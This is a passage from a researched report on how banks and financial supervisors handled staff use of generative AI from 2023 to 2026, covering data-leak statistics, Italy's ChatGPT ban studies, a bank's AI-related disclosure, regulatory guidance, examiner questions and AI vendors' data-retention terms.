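The 11% and 39.7% figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show how much the confidential share had changed by 2026. The 11% is a share of pasted data, while the 39.7% is a share of all interactions, including typed requests and file uploads. Cyberhaven may also have defined "sensitive" more broadly than "confidential". By 2026, many of these interactions also took place in tools that employers had approved and paid for.

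Other vendors' figures have similar problems. *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* (Underhill, 2025) reports that LayerX, a security company, found that 77% of employees shared sensitive company data through AI tools. Press reports disagree on whether the figure covers only sensitive data or any company data. If it covers any company data, most of the supposed leaks could be harmless.

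### Whether bans stopped unapproved use

Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for the use of AI tools for work without an employer's approval. Cyberhaven said in early 2023 that ChatGPT use was still growing exponentially even though more companies were blocking it. This is weak evidence that the blocks failed, because Cyberhaven combined data from all its clients. Use could have fallen to almost nothing at firms that blocked ChatGPT while growing quickly at the others.

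In 2026 Cyberhaven wrote that broad attempts to block AI "rarely reduce risk" because they lead staff to use it unseen. It offered no comparison of firms with and without blocks, and it sells monitoring software as an alternative. The argument is still plausible, because staff could use AI on their own phones. Software that counts pastes on company computers misses that use, so its measurements could make a block look more effective than it was.

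Restrictions at financial firms seem to have had some effect. In March 2024, employees at technology companies were five times as likely as those at financial firms to put company data into an AI tool. Blocks at banks probably explain part of the gap, but technology workers also write more code, one of the most popular uses of chatbots, and their employers often wanted them to experiment.

Employees also seem to have moved to approved accounts as these became available. In the 2024 report, 73.8% of workplace ChatGPT use went through non-corporate accounts, according to BetaNews' *AI adoption poses risks to corporate data*. In the 2026 report, personal accounts made up 32.3% of ChatGPT use. The share for Google's Gemini fell from 94.4% to 24.9%. These falls are large, though the mix of client companies may have changed between the reports.

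The share of workplace ChatGPT use that went through personal accounts fell from 73.8% to 32.3% between the two reports, but the amount of such use still rose if total workplace use grew to more than about 2.3 times its earlier level. Personal accounts also remained common for less established tools. They made up 58.2% of use for Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, and 60.9% for Perplexity, an AI search service.

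### Italy's ban as an experiment

Italy provided a cleaner test of what happens when people suddenly lose access to ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority banned it on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users there until 28 April. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because something outside the researchers' control takes a tool away from one group but not from similar groups.

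Researchers compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using public activity on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere:

effect of the ban = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)

If output fell by 8% in Italy and by 2% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points. The calculation assumes that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as programmers elsewhere.

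The earliest estimate of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing finished software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Such releases are rare, so the estimated fall was only 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 2.4% of these users publishing one on a typical day. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

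Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier study a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing them down, or the chatbot may have been a distraction.

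In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four weeks during it and four weeks afterwards. They measured productivity by the number of projects created, code changes saved and changes proposed to other projects. The ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, or about 0.4 of the roughly six actions Italian developers averaged each week. It also reduced the use of programming languages that were new to the developer by 8.4%.

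Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different measures and comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues' longer study is the better guide to the effect of a lasting ban. It found a productivity loss of a few percent for programmers working on public projects with the models of early 2023.

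Many Italians tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. Neither measure shows how many people reached ChatGPT. But a fall in programmers' output over four weeks would be hard to explain if nearly all of them had quickly regained access, so the ban seems to have kept many people out, even though it was easy to evade and guides were available online.

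Many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so an employer's block is harder to get around on a work computer than Italy's was. But an employee in London or New York could open ChatGPT on a phone without any special software, which an Italian could not do in April 2023. A bank's block was probably effective against pasting whole documents from a work computer but much less effective against typing short questions on a phone. The Italian studies cannot test this directly because they measured public code, not confidential data.

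### Community Bank

In May 2026 Community Bank, a small American bank, had to tell investors about a leak through an unapproved AI tool. The bank has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and its parent company had total assets of $1.58 billion at the end of March, according to CB Financial Services (2026).

CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC on 11 May, reports that the company's bank learned on 5 May of "an internal incident" in which someone had handled customer information with an unauthorized AI application. The information included customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, which criminals often use to open accounts in other people's names. The company decided on 7 May that the incident was material, meaning important enough that investors should know about it.

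A public company must report a cybersecurity incident to the SEC within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company had until 13 May and filed two business days early. Its filing was the first such report to result from unauthorized use of an AI tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The incident did not interrupt the bank's operations or customers' access to their accounts, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. It judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. The filing did not name the application or state how many customers were affected.

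In May, Wilson Sonsini could only presume that an employee was responsible. In June, American Banker reported that an employee had uploaded the data and that the bank said it had contacted the vendor before a model could train on it (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*). Outsiders cannot confirm that the data was kept out of training, and there is no public evidence that another user saw it.

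The case does not show whether blocks work, because an "unauthorized" application could be one the bank had blocked, one it had forbidden without blocking, or one nobody there had considered. The company said it would strengthen its existing controls, add new ones and improve its monitoring, which suggests it saw gaps in what it had.

Even without evidence that anyone had misused the data, the bank had to notify customers and deal with its regulators, and several law firms that bring class actions announced investigations. There was still no clear financial effect by the end of June. The parent company earned $4.3 million in the second quarter, up from $3.9 million in the first, according to CB Financial Services. Its spending on contracted services was $54,000 higher than a year earlier because of outsourced information security, but the company did not link the increase to the incident.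 Any lawsuits or penalties could still cost it far more.

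## What financial supervisors said and required

Community Bank reported its leak under a disclosure rule that does not mention AI. Financial supervisors also relied on existing rules during 2023 and 2024. They used reports, speeches and reminders to tell firms that their current duties covered generative AI. No major supervisor in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong or Singapore publicly ordered or advised banks to deny staff access to chatbots. US examiners did not receive detailed instructions until the autumn of 2026.

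### Whether a supervisor asked for the bans

In 2023, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the SEC and FINRA published no instructions for banks to restrict ChatGPT. Banks that explained their restrictions cited controls on outside software and fear of data leakage, and none mentioned an instruction from a regulator.

Private advice is harder to rule out because US examination findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish them without the agency's permission. An examiner could have asked in a meeting how a bank controlled ChatGPT, and the bank could have taken the question as a hint. The Telegraph reported that JPMorgan feared a regulatory response, not that it had received any criticism. Advice from American examiners would also not easily explain Deutsche Bank's restrictions, since its main supervisors are European.

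Italy's data protection authority gave no instructions to employers when it banned ChatGPT. South Korea came closer to a supervisory ban, through a rule nearly a decade older than ChatGPT. After cyberattacks in 2013, its financial regulators required firms to keep their internal systems separate from the internet. Korean banks therefore could not use a model running on an outside company's servers on their internal networks, whatever they thought of its risks. In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission announced a plan to loosen the rule, and firms could apply for exemptions to use generative AI.

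### What American agencies published in 2023 and 2024

Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC, gave one of the earliest detailed statements in a speech at a June 2023 conference for bank risk and compliance staff. He advised banks to introduce AI in stages, build controls alongside the product, and approach regulators early instead of asking forgiveness later. The speech had no legal force, but the OCC examines the main banks of JPMorgan, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. A compliance officer could have used the speech to defend either a block or a small, supervised trial.

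The same month, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer protection law, published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, a report on customer service. The bureau estimated that 37% of Americans had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022, and it described customers who could not get a correct answer or reach a person. It warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognize that a customer was disputing a charge. Many of the chatbots it described followed simple scripts and did not use large language models. The report created no new duty and had little bearing on employees' use of AI for tasks such as writing memos.

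In December 2023 the OCC listed AI as an emerging risk in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective*, a report on dangers to the banks it supervises. It asked banks to manage AI as they would any other technology, with effort proportionate to the risk, but did not list permitted uses. It warned about problems including models whose results are hard to explain, privacy, and dependence on suppliers.

In a June 2024 speech on financial stability, Hsu described a typical progression in which AI first supplies information to people, then works alongside them, and finally acts for them as an agent. He suggested that banks set up gates between these stages and move on only when their controls were ready. This gave banks a workable way to decide which uses to allow first, though Hsu did not specify what evidence would be enough to pass a gate.

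The US Treasury published two reports in 2024. The first, in March, covered cybersecurity and fraud and drew on interviews with 42 companies. It found a growing gap between large banks, which could build their own AI systems and had plenty of data on fraud, and small banks, which had to rely on suppliers. The second, in December, followed a public request for comments. It recommended that firms check each AI use against existing law before deployment and periodically afterward. It also asked regulators to look for gaps in their frameworks, suggesting that existing rules might not be sufficient.

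In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in software that steers investors' behavior. Its broad definition would have covered many ordinary tools as well as AI. Firms objected, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. The rule would mainly have affected dealings with investors, so it is unlikely to have influenced the bans on staff use of chatbots, which were already in place.

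### How existing rules apply to one email

FINRA gave the clearest statement of the "existing rules apply" position in Regulatory Notice 24-09, published on 27 June 2024. It told brokerage firms that its rules are technology-neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI, whether they build a tool or buy it. FINRA said the notice created no new requirements, but the existing rules are binding and FINRA can fine firms that break them.

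Suppose an adviser at a brokerage firm asks the firm's internal AI assistant to write an email recommending a bond fund to a retired client. The assistant writes three good paragraphs but falsely adds that the fund has never had a losing year, and the adviser sends the email.

FINRA Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced and bars false or misleading claims. The firm is responsible for the sentence about losing years, just as if the adviser had made it up. The email also recommends an investment, so the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies. The adviser needs a reasonable basis, beyond the chatbot's text, for believing that the fund serves this client's interests.

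FINRA's review requirements for an email drafted by an AI assistant depend on how many retail investors receive it. If the email goes to 25 or fewer within 30 days, FINRA classes it as correspondence, and the firm must have a system for reviewing correspondence but need not approve each message in advance. If the same text goes to more than 25 in that period, it is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before it is sent. It is less clear how to count recipients when the assistant writes 200 different emails from one request, because the rule was written with mass mailings in mind.

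The firm must also keep a copy of the email under the record-keeping rule that led to the WhatsApp fines. FINRA did not settle in the notice whether the firm must also keep the adviser's request and any unsent drafts. A cautious firm would store everything, which requires a system that can record both requests and drafts.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its staff through written procedures. FINRA said that if a firm uses generative AI for this supervision, for example to review employees' emails, its procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability, data privacy and integrity, and model risk management.

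Existing rules therefore answer most of the questions about this email without needing a definition of AI. They are harder to apply when they depend on a count or category designed for human work. FINRA invited firms to ask for guidance in such cases and said it would consider whether its rules needed to change.

### Supervisors outside the United States

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, opened a discussion on AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. They summarized the responses in October 2023 and made no policy proposals. In April 2024, at the government's request, the FCA published an update that matched its existing rules to the government's five principles for AI. For accountability, for example, it cited the regime that makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a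 firm. The Bank of England made similar points in a letter to ministers.

The two British authorities also surveyed firms about their use of AI and what limited it. In the results, published in November 2024, three quarters of the firms said they already used some form of AI. The regulatory constraint firms mentioned most was data protection law, which covers every industry and which neither authority writes. Firms that answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than the rest, but the result suggests that a clearer statement from financial supervisors would have removed only some of the constraints.

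The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) was more specific. In a circular of 19 August 2024, it told banks what it expected when they used generative AI with customers. Banks should keep a person involved in the early stages of deployment so that customers do not receive unchecked output. They should also tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI and, where practicable, let them opt out or ask for a person. The circular is not legislation, but the HKMA licenses banks in Hong Kong, so they have a strong reason to follow it.

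The same month, the HKMA announced a sandbox, a supervised setting in which banks could test generative AI with technical help and early supervisory feedback. In December, it chose a first group of 10 banks and 15 proposed uses. A bank in the sandbox could ask the supervisor about its own design, which a general statement does not allow. The arrangement takes a lot of staff time, though, and would be hard to extend to the thousands of banks in the United States.

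In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) examined how several banks managed AI, and it published its observations that December. It described good practices such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and testing the more important ones more thoroughly. It also observed that most of the banks still used generative AI only to help their own staff, not to deal directly with customers. The paper recorded what banks were already doing as much as it gave instructions. OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, had given its 30,000 employees an internal chatbot a year before the paper was published.

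The European Union's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, with later starting dates for most of its duties. It regulates AI according to use. Assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance for individuals are high-risk uses. A staff assistant that summarizes documents is not high-risk, but it could fall under the high-risk rules if the bank adapted it to rank job applicants. For ordinary staff use, the most direct duty was to make sure that employees understood AI well enough to use it. That duty applied from February 2025.

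The table shows the legal force of each main document and whether it covered the internal assistants that banks were adopting.

| Date | Document | Legal force | Bearing on staff assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | CFPB report on chatbots | None of its own; it described existing law | Little; it concerned customers |
| October 2023 | Bank of England and FCA summary of responses | None | General |
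| December 2023 | OCC risk report | None; a published view of risks | General |
| March 2024 | Treasury report on cybersecurity | None; the Treasury recommended steps | Partial; it concerned security and fraud |
| April 2024 | FCA update on AI | None of its own; it described existing rules | General |
| June 2024 | FINRA Notice 24-09 | None of its own; the rules it cited are binding | Direct |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding law | Mainly a duty to train staff |
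| August 2024 | HKMA circular | Supervisory guidance | Little; it concerned customers |
| December 2024 | MAS paper | None; it described good practice | Direct |
| December 2024 | Treasury report on AI in finance | None; the Treasury recommended steps | General |

Several of these documents came out after large banks had begun giving staff internal assistants. JPMorgan's assistant was in wide use by late July 2024, a month after FINRA's notice and before the HKMA, MAS and second Treasury publications. None of the supervisors set a test that an internal assistant had to pass.

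### From general warnings to examiners' questions

In its December 2025 risk report, the OCC warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Two years earlier, the agency had presented AI mainly as a risk for banks to manage, without the same emphasis on the risk of investing too little. It still warned about the technology in its next report, in May 2026, saying that AI was making fraud and cyberattacks faster and easier while also helping banks defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

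When the federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026, they left out generative AI and agents, which are AI systems that take actions through other software. They said such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. They planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI to collect evidence before deciding whether to act. The Treasury offered a shared vocabulary and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which a partnership of officials and industry had developed, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.

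Examiners asked questions in the meantime. In June 2026 three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. The story, which appeared as The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, gave an unusually full list of the questions:

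- Can a tool reach, or work out, information beyond what it has permission to use?
- Does the bank have a "kill switch", and who has the authority to use it?
- Do the supplier's own subcontractors meet the bank's security standards?
- How would the bank stop using a supplier that suffered a security breach?

A bank can stop an AI assistant from opening a payroll file, but the assistant may still estimate someone's salary from budgets and staff lists it is allowed to read. Ordinary access controls restrict individual files and do not prevent that kind of inference.

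The three people who spoke to Reuters said the examiners were gathering information, not restricting particular uses, and one said AI now came up in every bank examination. The questions may still affect banks in much the same way as restrictions, because a risk manager who hears that examiners have asked about kill switches will probably want one before the next examination.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for restraint in supervising AI. In May she said that the Fed should consider whether its guidance was "fit for the future". In July she discussed a draft report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, and said that "lower-risk uses of AI should receive a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" (Bowman, 2026, *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). She wanted banks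 to state exactly how they used AI and whether the use was material, meaning important to their business or legal duties, and wanted this to determine how many controls they needed. Bowman was giving her own views, not the Fed's policy.

*Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reported that the FSB's draft contains 12 sound practices and applies to all types of financial firm, including asset managers and brokers. Smaller firms might need only some of the practices. In another speech that month, Bowman said banks should add to their existing risk frameworks instead of building new ones, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). She accepted that using AI to influence credit decisions about individual customers raises harder legal problems than other uses.

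State regulators were the first in the country to publish a detailed guide for examiners on AI. States supervise about 79% of US banks, mostly smaller ones (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 16 September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The guide applies to state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies, and it covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk had left out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). For about seven weeks, small state banks therefore had a more detailed account of what their examiners might ask than national banks had.

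US regulators' questions to banks became more pointed in the autumn of 2026. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that they were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models, let agents defend their networks, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure. By late 2026 the supervisors' main worry was what an AI system might do inside a bank or in an attacker's hands, whereas in early 2023 banks had worried about what an employee might paste into a chatbot.

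### OCC Bulletin 2026-54

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which includes a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The agency called it the first guidance of its kind, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). At most it was the first federal guidance, since the states had published theirs in September.

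"Super intelligence" in the title means AI. An executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October introduced it as the government's term, and the OCC adopted it. The agency defines the term as the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The definition does not require a system to be more intelligent than people or to reach any other level of ability, and one of the OCC's examples is a simple agent that follows fixed rules.

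The OCC's framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may do under each.

| Pillar | Subject | What an examiner might look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the system may do | A record of who can start it, which data it can open and which actions it can take |
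| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | An assessment before launch and after important changes |
| Control | How the bank prevents unsafe or unauthorized actions | Human approval, narrow permissions, protection for requests and logs |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | A named owner, a complete inventory, reports of incidents |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A tested way to suspend the system and a fallback process |
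| Assurance | How the bank knows its controls still work | Test results, reviews of suppliers, internal audits |

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who had taken the loan-reading software through a bank's approval process, but the parts on human control are more specific to AI. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Approval in advance is safer for a single large payment, but it becomes impractical when a system makes thousands of small decisions an hour, because the reviewer would either delay the work or start approving decisions without reading them.

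The OCC suggests sorting uses into risk tiers by the consequences of a failure, how far the bank has handed over decisions, and the amount of human oversight, rather than by the model's technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is riskier in most respects than an assistant that writes internal memos, even if the assistant runs on a far more advanced model. If the agent misreads an invoice, the money leaves the bank, perhaps before any employee notices, and the bank may not get it back. A figure the assistant invents stays in a draft until someone reads it. The relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse an error, how much the error would cost customers, how sensitive the data is and how many other systems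 the tool can reach.

This approach has a weakness, because a draft's consequences depend on how people use it. A lending officer might paste the assistant's summary of a borrower into a credit file, so that a use the bank had placed in a low tier would affect a loan. The OCC partly deals with this by suggesting that banks document what a system is not designed to do and reassess it when its use changes, but that works only if somebody notices the change. The model's ability also matters more than the example suggests, since a more capable system may find more ways to use the same permissions.

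The framework is not binding. The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The agency also said it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway, since they typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder noted, and a bank that knows the examiner's checklist has a reason to prepare for it.

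Examiners now have less power to make banks act on their findings, though. The new limits on matters requiring attention (MRAs) took effect two days before the OCC issued the bulletin, which gave examiners their most detailed questions about AI. An OCC examiner who finds that a bank has no inventory of its AI agents may now be able to record only an observation, which leaves the response to the bank.

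### Whether vague guidance slowed adoption

Critics argue that the agencies' general statements left banks to guess what was acceptable. If a bank's risk and compliance staff can't tell what an examiner will accept, refusing a tool is the safe choice, because examiners rarely criticize a bank for not adopting one. Vague guidance can therefore restrict banks more than a strict rule, which at least makes clear what is allowed. An opinion article in American Banker made a similar complaint about the 2026 guidance on model risk, which it said left bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. The critics' explanation is plausible, because the agencies have accepted that their guidance on suppliers had a similar effect.

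Defenders reply that general guidance let banks proceed without waiting for permission. Detailed rules from early 2023 would have described public chatbots that produced text, and would have been out of date by the time banks had internal assistants connected to their own documents, let alone agents. Regulators share this worry. The people who spoke to Reuters in June 2026 said AI was advancing far faster than the normal rulemaking cycle, and that formal guidance could quickly become outdated. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that definitive guidance might be impractical but wrote that banks still had to deal with the risks.

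For internal assistants at the largest banks, the timing supports the defenders of the supervisors' guidance. The main American rules hardly changed between February 2023, when the banks restricted ChatGPT, and the summer of 2024, when JPMorgan's assistant had tens of thousands of users. The guidance was equally vague throughout, so it cannot explain why the banks changed course. Morgan Stanley and OCBC did not wait for clear instructions. Morgan Stanley announced its system in March 2023 under the same uncertainty as its competitors, and OCBC gave its staff a chatbot before Singapore's supervisor had published its observations.

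Despite this evidence, vague guidance may still have delayed adoption. Banks might have moved in six months instead of eighteen if a regulator had confirmed early on that a recorded internal assistant was acceptable. No comparable group of banks received such a confirmation in 2023, so the length of any delay is guesswork. The examples also come from very large banks, which employ enough lawyers to interpret a general principle and can speak to their examiners often. A community bank with two compliance officers is more likely to wait until others have gone first. Vague guidance probably slowed adoption most at these smaller banks and in uses such as lending and customer service, where a mistake can break consumer protection law.

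By late 2026 some politicians thought the agencies were being too permissive. In September a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Federal agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance that year, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks and to escalate that criticism. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing AI-related risks, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported.

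The senator's targets presumably included the joint FDIC and OCC rule on MRAs, which still took effect a few weeks later. The OCC defends the rule as directing attention to problems that could seriously hurt a bank. The agency can also be stricter with the firms that use the most AI. Its revised enforcement policy allows it to act against a large or complex bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. But a test based on material financial harm is poorly suited to AI agents with excessive permissions. Such an agent may work without trouble for months and then cause a large loss in minutes, and an examiner may find it hard to prove beforehand that the loss was foreseeable.

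## Contract and hosting terms that made approval possible

The supervisors' rules hardly changed, but the companies selling language models rewrote their terms. Fortune reported in 2023 that JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank had indicated they would allow ChatGPT once they had fully vetted it. The public chatbot would probably have failed that vetting because its terms gave business customers almost no protection. By the end of August 2023, OpenAI was selling a version with terms that a bank could at least use as a starting point for negotiation.

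### From consumer terms to business terms

Anyone who used ChatGPT in March 2023 accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023). OpenAI could use conversations to improve its services unless the user filled in an opt-out form. The user had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, but OpenAI accepted no matching duty for the user's text. If someone sued OpenAI over what a user had typed, the user had to cover the cost. OpenAI limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. If a bank employee pasted a client's merger plans into the free version and they leaked, the bank could have recovered at most $100 under those terms.

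OpenAI made its first important change on 1 March 2023, a week after JPMorgan's restriction became public. The change applied to the API, through which a company's own software sends text to a model, but not to the ChatGPT website. In its *API data usage policies* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train on API data unless the customer opted in. It would keep the data for at most 30 days to check for abuse, unless the law required longer. Until then, OpenAI could have trained on API data too, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. Morgan Stanley announced its GPT-4 service two weeks after the change, but must have started work on it earlier.

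On 25 April 2023, OpenAI gave users of the ChatGPT website a setting to keep their chats out of training, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* explains that the company still stored those chats for 30 days and could review them for abuse. The setting did little for a bank, because each employee controlled it and the bank could not check it.

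OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, on 28 August 2023. *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) promised no training on business data, encryption, and a console for managing employees' accounts. OpenAI also had a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a supplier's security controls. The same day, OpenAI updated its *Business terms* (2023), the contract that covered both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API.

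| Term | Public ChatGPT, March 2023 | Business terms, August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Allowed unless the user opted out | Not allowed |
| Storage | No stated limit | Deletion within 30 days of the contract's end; 30 days for API data under a separate policy |
| Who may read the text | No stated limit | Staff and contractors who need to know and have a duty of confidentiality |
| Place of processing | No commitment | No commitment in the main terms |
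| Customer's right to audit | None | None in the main terms |
| OpenAI's maximum liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Copyright and similar claims against the service | The user covered OpenAI's costs | OpenAI covered the customer's costs, with exceptions |

Confidentiality terms improved the most. OpenAI now had to treat a customer's text as confidential and was responsible if its staff or contractors disclosed it. Liability terms improved much less. If a bank paid $2 million a year and a leak cost it $50 million, it could recover only $2 million unless it could show gross negligence or willful misconduct. For a breach of confidentiality, the bank could also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but these counted toward the same $2 million limit.

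These were OpenAI's standard terms. Large banks negotiate their own contracts and keep them secret, so some probably got audit rights or a higher cap. Small banks would have had more trouble getting either.

OpenAI later let API customers choose where their text is stored. OpenAI's *Your data* lists ten storage regions as of November 2026. But OpenAI guarantees that the model will also run in the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. A British bank that stores its text in Britain may therefore have it processed abroad.

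### Models hosted in a bank's cloud account

Banks could also get models from the companies that already rented them computing power. Microsoft made its Azure OpenAI Service generally available to business customers on 16 January 2023 and added the model behind ChatGPT in March. Amazon announced Bedrock, a similar service with models from several developers, including Anthropic, in April and opened it to all customers on 28 September.

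With a hosted model, the bank's software sends a request over a private connection to a service in the bank's own cloud account. The cloud company's computers run the model and return the answer. The bank can apply the access rules, encryption and record-keeping it already uses for other cloud software. Its lawyers can also start from an existing contract with Microsoft or Amazon, which is much easier than starting from a new supplier's standard terms.

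The bank's cloud account is private, but the bank does not own the model or the machine, and the machine has to decrypt the text to process it. In 2023, Microsoft kept requests for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and authorized employees could read the ones its software flagged. Customers could apply for an exemption. Amazon said its Bedrock service did not store requests or share them with the models' developers.

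Microsoft's service went on sale a month before the banks' restrictions became public, so banks could get a model with business terms without waiting for ChatGPT Enterprise. Better terms made approval possible, but they alone do not explain why most banks took another year or more to give staff an assistant.

### What "no training" and "zero retention" promise

When a vendor promises "no training", it agrees not to use a customer's text to improve its models. It may still store the text, let authorized staff read it, and hand it over if a court orders it to. The promise covers only the customer's business accounts, so it doesn't protect a client memo that a bank employee pastes into a personal account. As of March 2026, OpenAI still trained on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opted out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026).

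"Zero retention" is a stronger promise, under which the vendor does not keep requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI grants it to API customers by approval. The exceptions that OpenAI lists are easy to miss:

- Features that need stored data, such as saved conversations, uploaded files and some agents, still store it.
- OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if its software flags possible child sexual abuse material.
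- Encrypted intermediate calculations may stay on the machine for up to 24 hours, so that similar requests run faster.
- Outside tools connected to the model follow their own suppliers' storage rules.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer after written notice. In some cases its staff may then read text that its software flags.

Zero retention also applies only to the vendor. A brokerage firm must still keep its business messages, so it needs its own record of what its staff send and receive.

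Vendors keep text mainly to catch misuse. A single request may look harmless even when it is part of an attack. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. A vendor that deletes each conversation immediately cannot connect the two.

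This conflict became acute on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required at least 30 days' storage even for customers who had zero retention. The rule applied to customers using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so hosting it in a cloud account did not avoid the requirement. The next day, The Verge reported, according to Reuters, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information, much as the banks had been about ChatGPT in 2023.

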